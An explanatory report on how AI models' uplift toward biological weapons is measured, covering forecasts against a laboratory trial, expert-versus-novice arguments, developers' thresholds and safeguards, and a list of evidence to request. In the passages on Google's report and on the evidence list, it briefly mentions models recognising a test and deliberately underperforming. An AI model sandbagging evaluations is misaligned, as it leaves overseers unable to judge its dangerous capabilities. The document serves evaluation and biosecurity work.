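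| Group | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists were the furthest off, though this could partly be chance because there were only 17 of them. They seem to have overestimated the novices more than the models. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, which happens to match Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the five core tasks. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates but expected models to double them.

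Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So although the trial had surprised the forecasters, they mostly treated it as modest evidence about the wider risk.

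They reacted similarly to hypothetical results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate. This may be partly because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

The forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected, although the forecasters had just overestimated the laboratory results.

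One negative trial does not rule out uplift. Suppose a model that passed the knowledge test has a 25% probability of giving uplift, and it is then tested in a trial with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the trial had a 73% chance of detecting the uplift, a negative result would lower that probability to 9%. If it had a 36% chance, the probability would fall only to 18%. The Boston trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

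The trial's conditions could also have skewed its result in either direction. Participants couldn't ask anyone for advice, and many may not have learned to use the models well. METR's author adds that it can take months for others to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and connect the steps. METR's author says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

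METR proposes running an in-depth trial about every six months and using its results to interpret the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each new model. If a trial found no uplift from models with a certain benchmark score, that would give some reassurance about another model with a similar score and similar abilities, but less about one that had gained a new ability, such as acting as an agent. METR's author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The Boston trial cost more than the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and adding another model costs little once the participants are there.

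### Whether experts gain first

Another objection is that trials with novices test the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If safeguards were added only after a trial showed that the model helped novices, the safeguards might come long after the model had become useful to a trained attacker. Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

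Recent tests support part of this argument. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, but that the experts still had to make up for its weak judgement.

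The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one adult in a million would try to cause an epidemic, and that a country has 200 million adults, 100,000 of them trained biologists. The country would then have about 200 dangerous people, but on average only 0.1 dangerous biologists. Biologists would add as much to the risk as everyone else only if each dangerous biologist were about 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice. This is possible while novices have almost no chance, but becomes less plausible as models improve their chances. The calculation also depends on the wish to do harm being equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is.

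Experts may also gain less from a model, as the trials with doctors suggest, because they already know much of what it could tell them. But an expert in one field can be nearly a novice in another. The people who gain most may be those who have some laboratory training but lack a particular piece of knowledge. They outnumber specialists and are more capable than the participants in Boston, and no published laboratory trial has tested them.

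Trials with trained people could give an earlier warning of danger, and trials with novices could show whether it is spreading to a much larger group. Active Site has suggested extending its method to other groups, such as PhD students. Because trained people differ so much in experience, researchers could compare each person with themselves by giving them two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. However, people who used the model first could learn something from it that helps them in the second task.

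### How developers use tests to set safeguards

Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the experts needed to develop a new one.

For CB-1, Anthropic uses automated tests and sets a mark for each at which it considers the result notable. The September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 were:

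| Test | Notable if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | at least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Two long virology tasks for an agent | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | all criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross" CB-1, but applies the safeguards as if it did. These include filters that check requests in real time, controls on who can bypass them, and rewards for people who report ways around them. The company is using the tests as recommended in the invented example. High scores mean the tests can no longer rule out uplift, but they don't establish it. The scores also differ little between recent models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 got 0.55 and Mythos 5 got 0.59.

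A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test measures the relevant ability. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because its results may be weak evidence of whether the designs would work. The automatic grading can reject a valid approach and accept a design that would not produce a functioning virus.

Decisions about CB-2 depend more on exercises with people, and these decisions have become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, biology experts rated the uplift at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.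 MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that such decisions may rest on fewer than ten experts. With ratings this far apart, replacing one or two reviewers could change the overall assessment.

In another exercise, teams of biologists and people skilled at using models planned how to protect a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists. This suggests that the model supplied much of the knowledge the other teams lacked. But the exercise didn't measure the model's effect, because every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but participants' impressions are a poor substitute for a control group, as the Nigerian study showed.

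The November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 raise the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another considered the task impossible in the time allowed without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. This is a fair criticism. *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities strictly in or out. An overall judgement can take in more evidence than a pass mark, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

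As a precaution, OpenAI also treated a 2025 product that could browse the web and run programs as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, and switched on the matching safeguards. According to the product's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company did so without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause serious harm.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against a critical capability level, Google's term for a danger threshold. It lists static evaluations, tests with fixed questions, as an addition to that assessment. It also covers testing by outsiders and the possibility that the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Google, too, therefore treats a knowledge score as only one piece of the evidence.

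### What evidence to ask for

Anyone judging a claim about a model's uplift could ask for the following, roughly in order from the quickest to obtain to the slowest:

1. A statement, written before testing, of who might misuse the model, for what, and which results would lead to which safeguards. This settles what the later results will mean, and makes it harder to move a threshold once a model has reached it.
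2. Scores on knowledge tests that some current models still fail. A low score can make uplift unlikely for the tasks the test covers. A high score can't establish it.
3. The same scores from a version without safety training, in several formats, with checks for deliberate underperformance. These show whether a low score can be trusted.
4. Results from the model working as an agent on long tasks, graded on whether the final product would work. These show which steps no longer need a skilled person. They can't show whether someone could carry out the physical work.
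5. A randomized comparison of people planning a task with and without the model, with complete transcripts. This can show whether people get correct advice and recognise it. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues gained a great deal at a computer, so a positive result here doesn't settle what would happen in a laboratory.
6. A randomized laboratory trial with novices that records each step and reports how large an effect it could have missed. This can measure the average uplift for those people, tasks and models. It can't rule out a rare success or a larger effect from a later model.
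7. A similar trial with people who have some laboratory training. This can show whether a model removes the particular obstacles that stop them, possibly before novices benefit at all.
8. Tests of the safeguards themselves, repeated after release, including how often they block legitimate research. These can't show how dangerous the model is without safeguards, but they can show how much of its dangerous help remains within an attacker's reach and what the protection costs everyone else.
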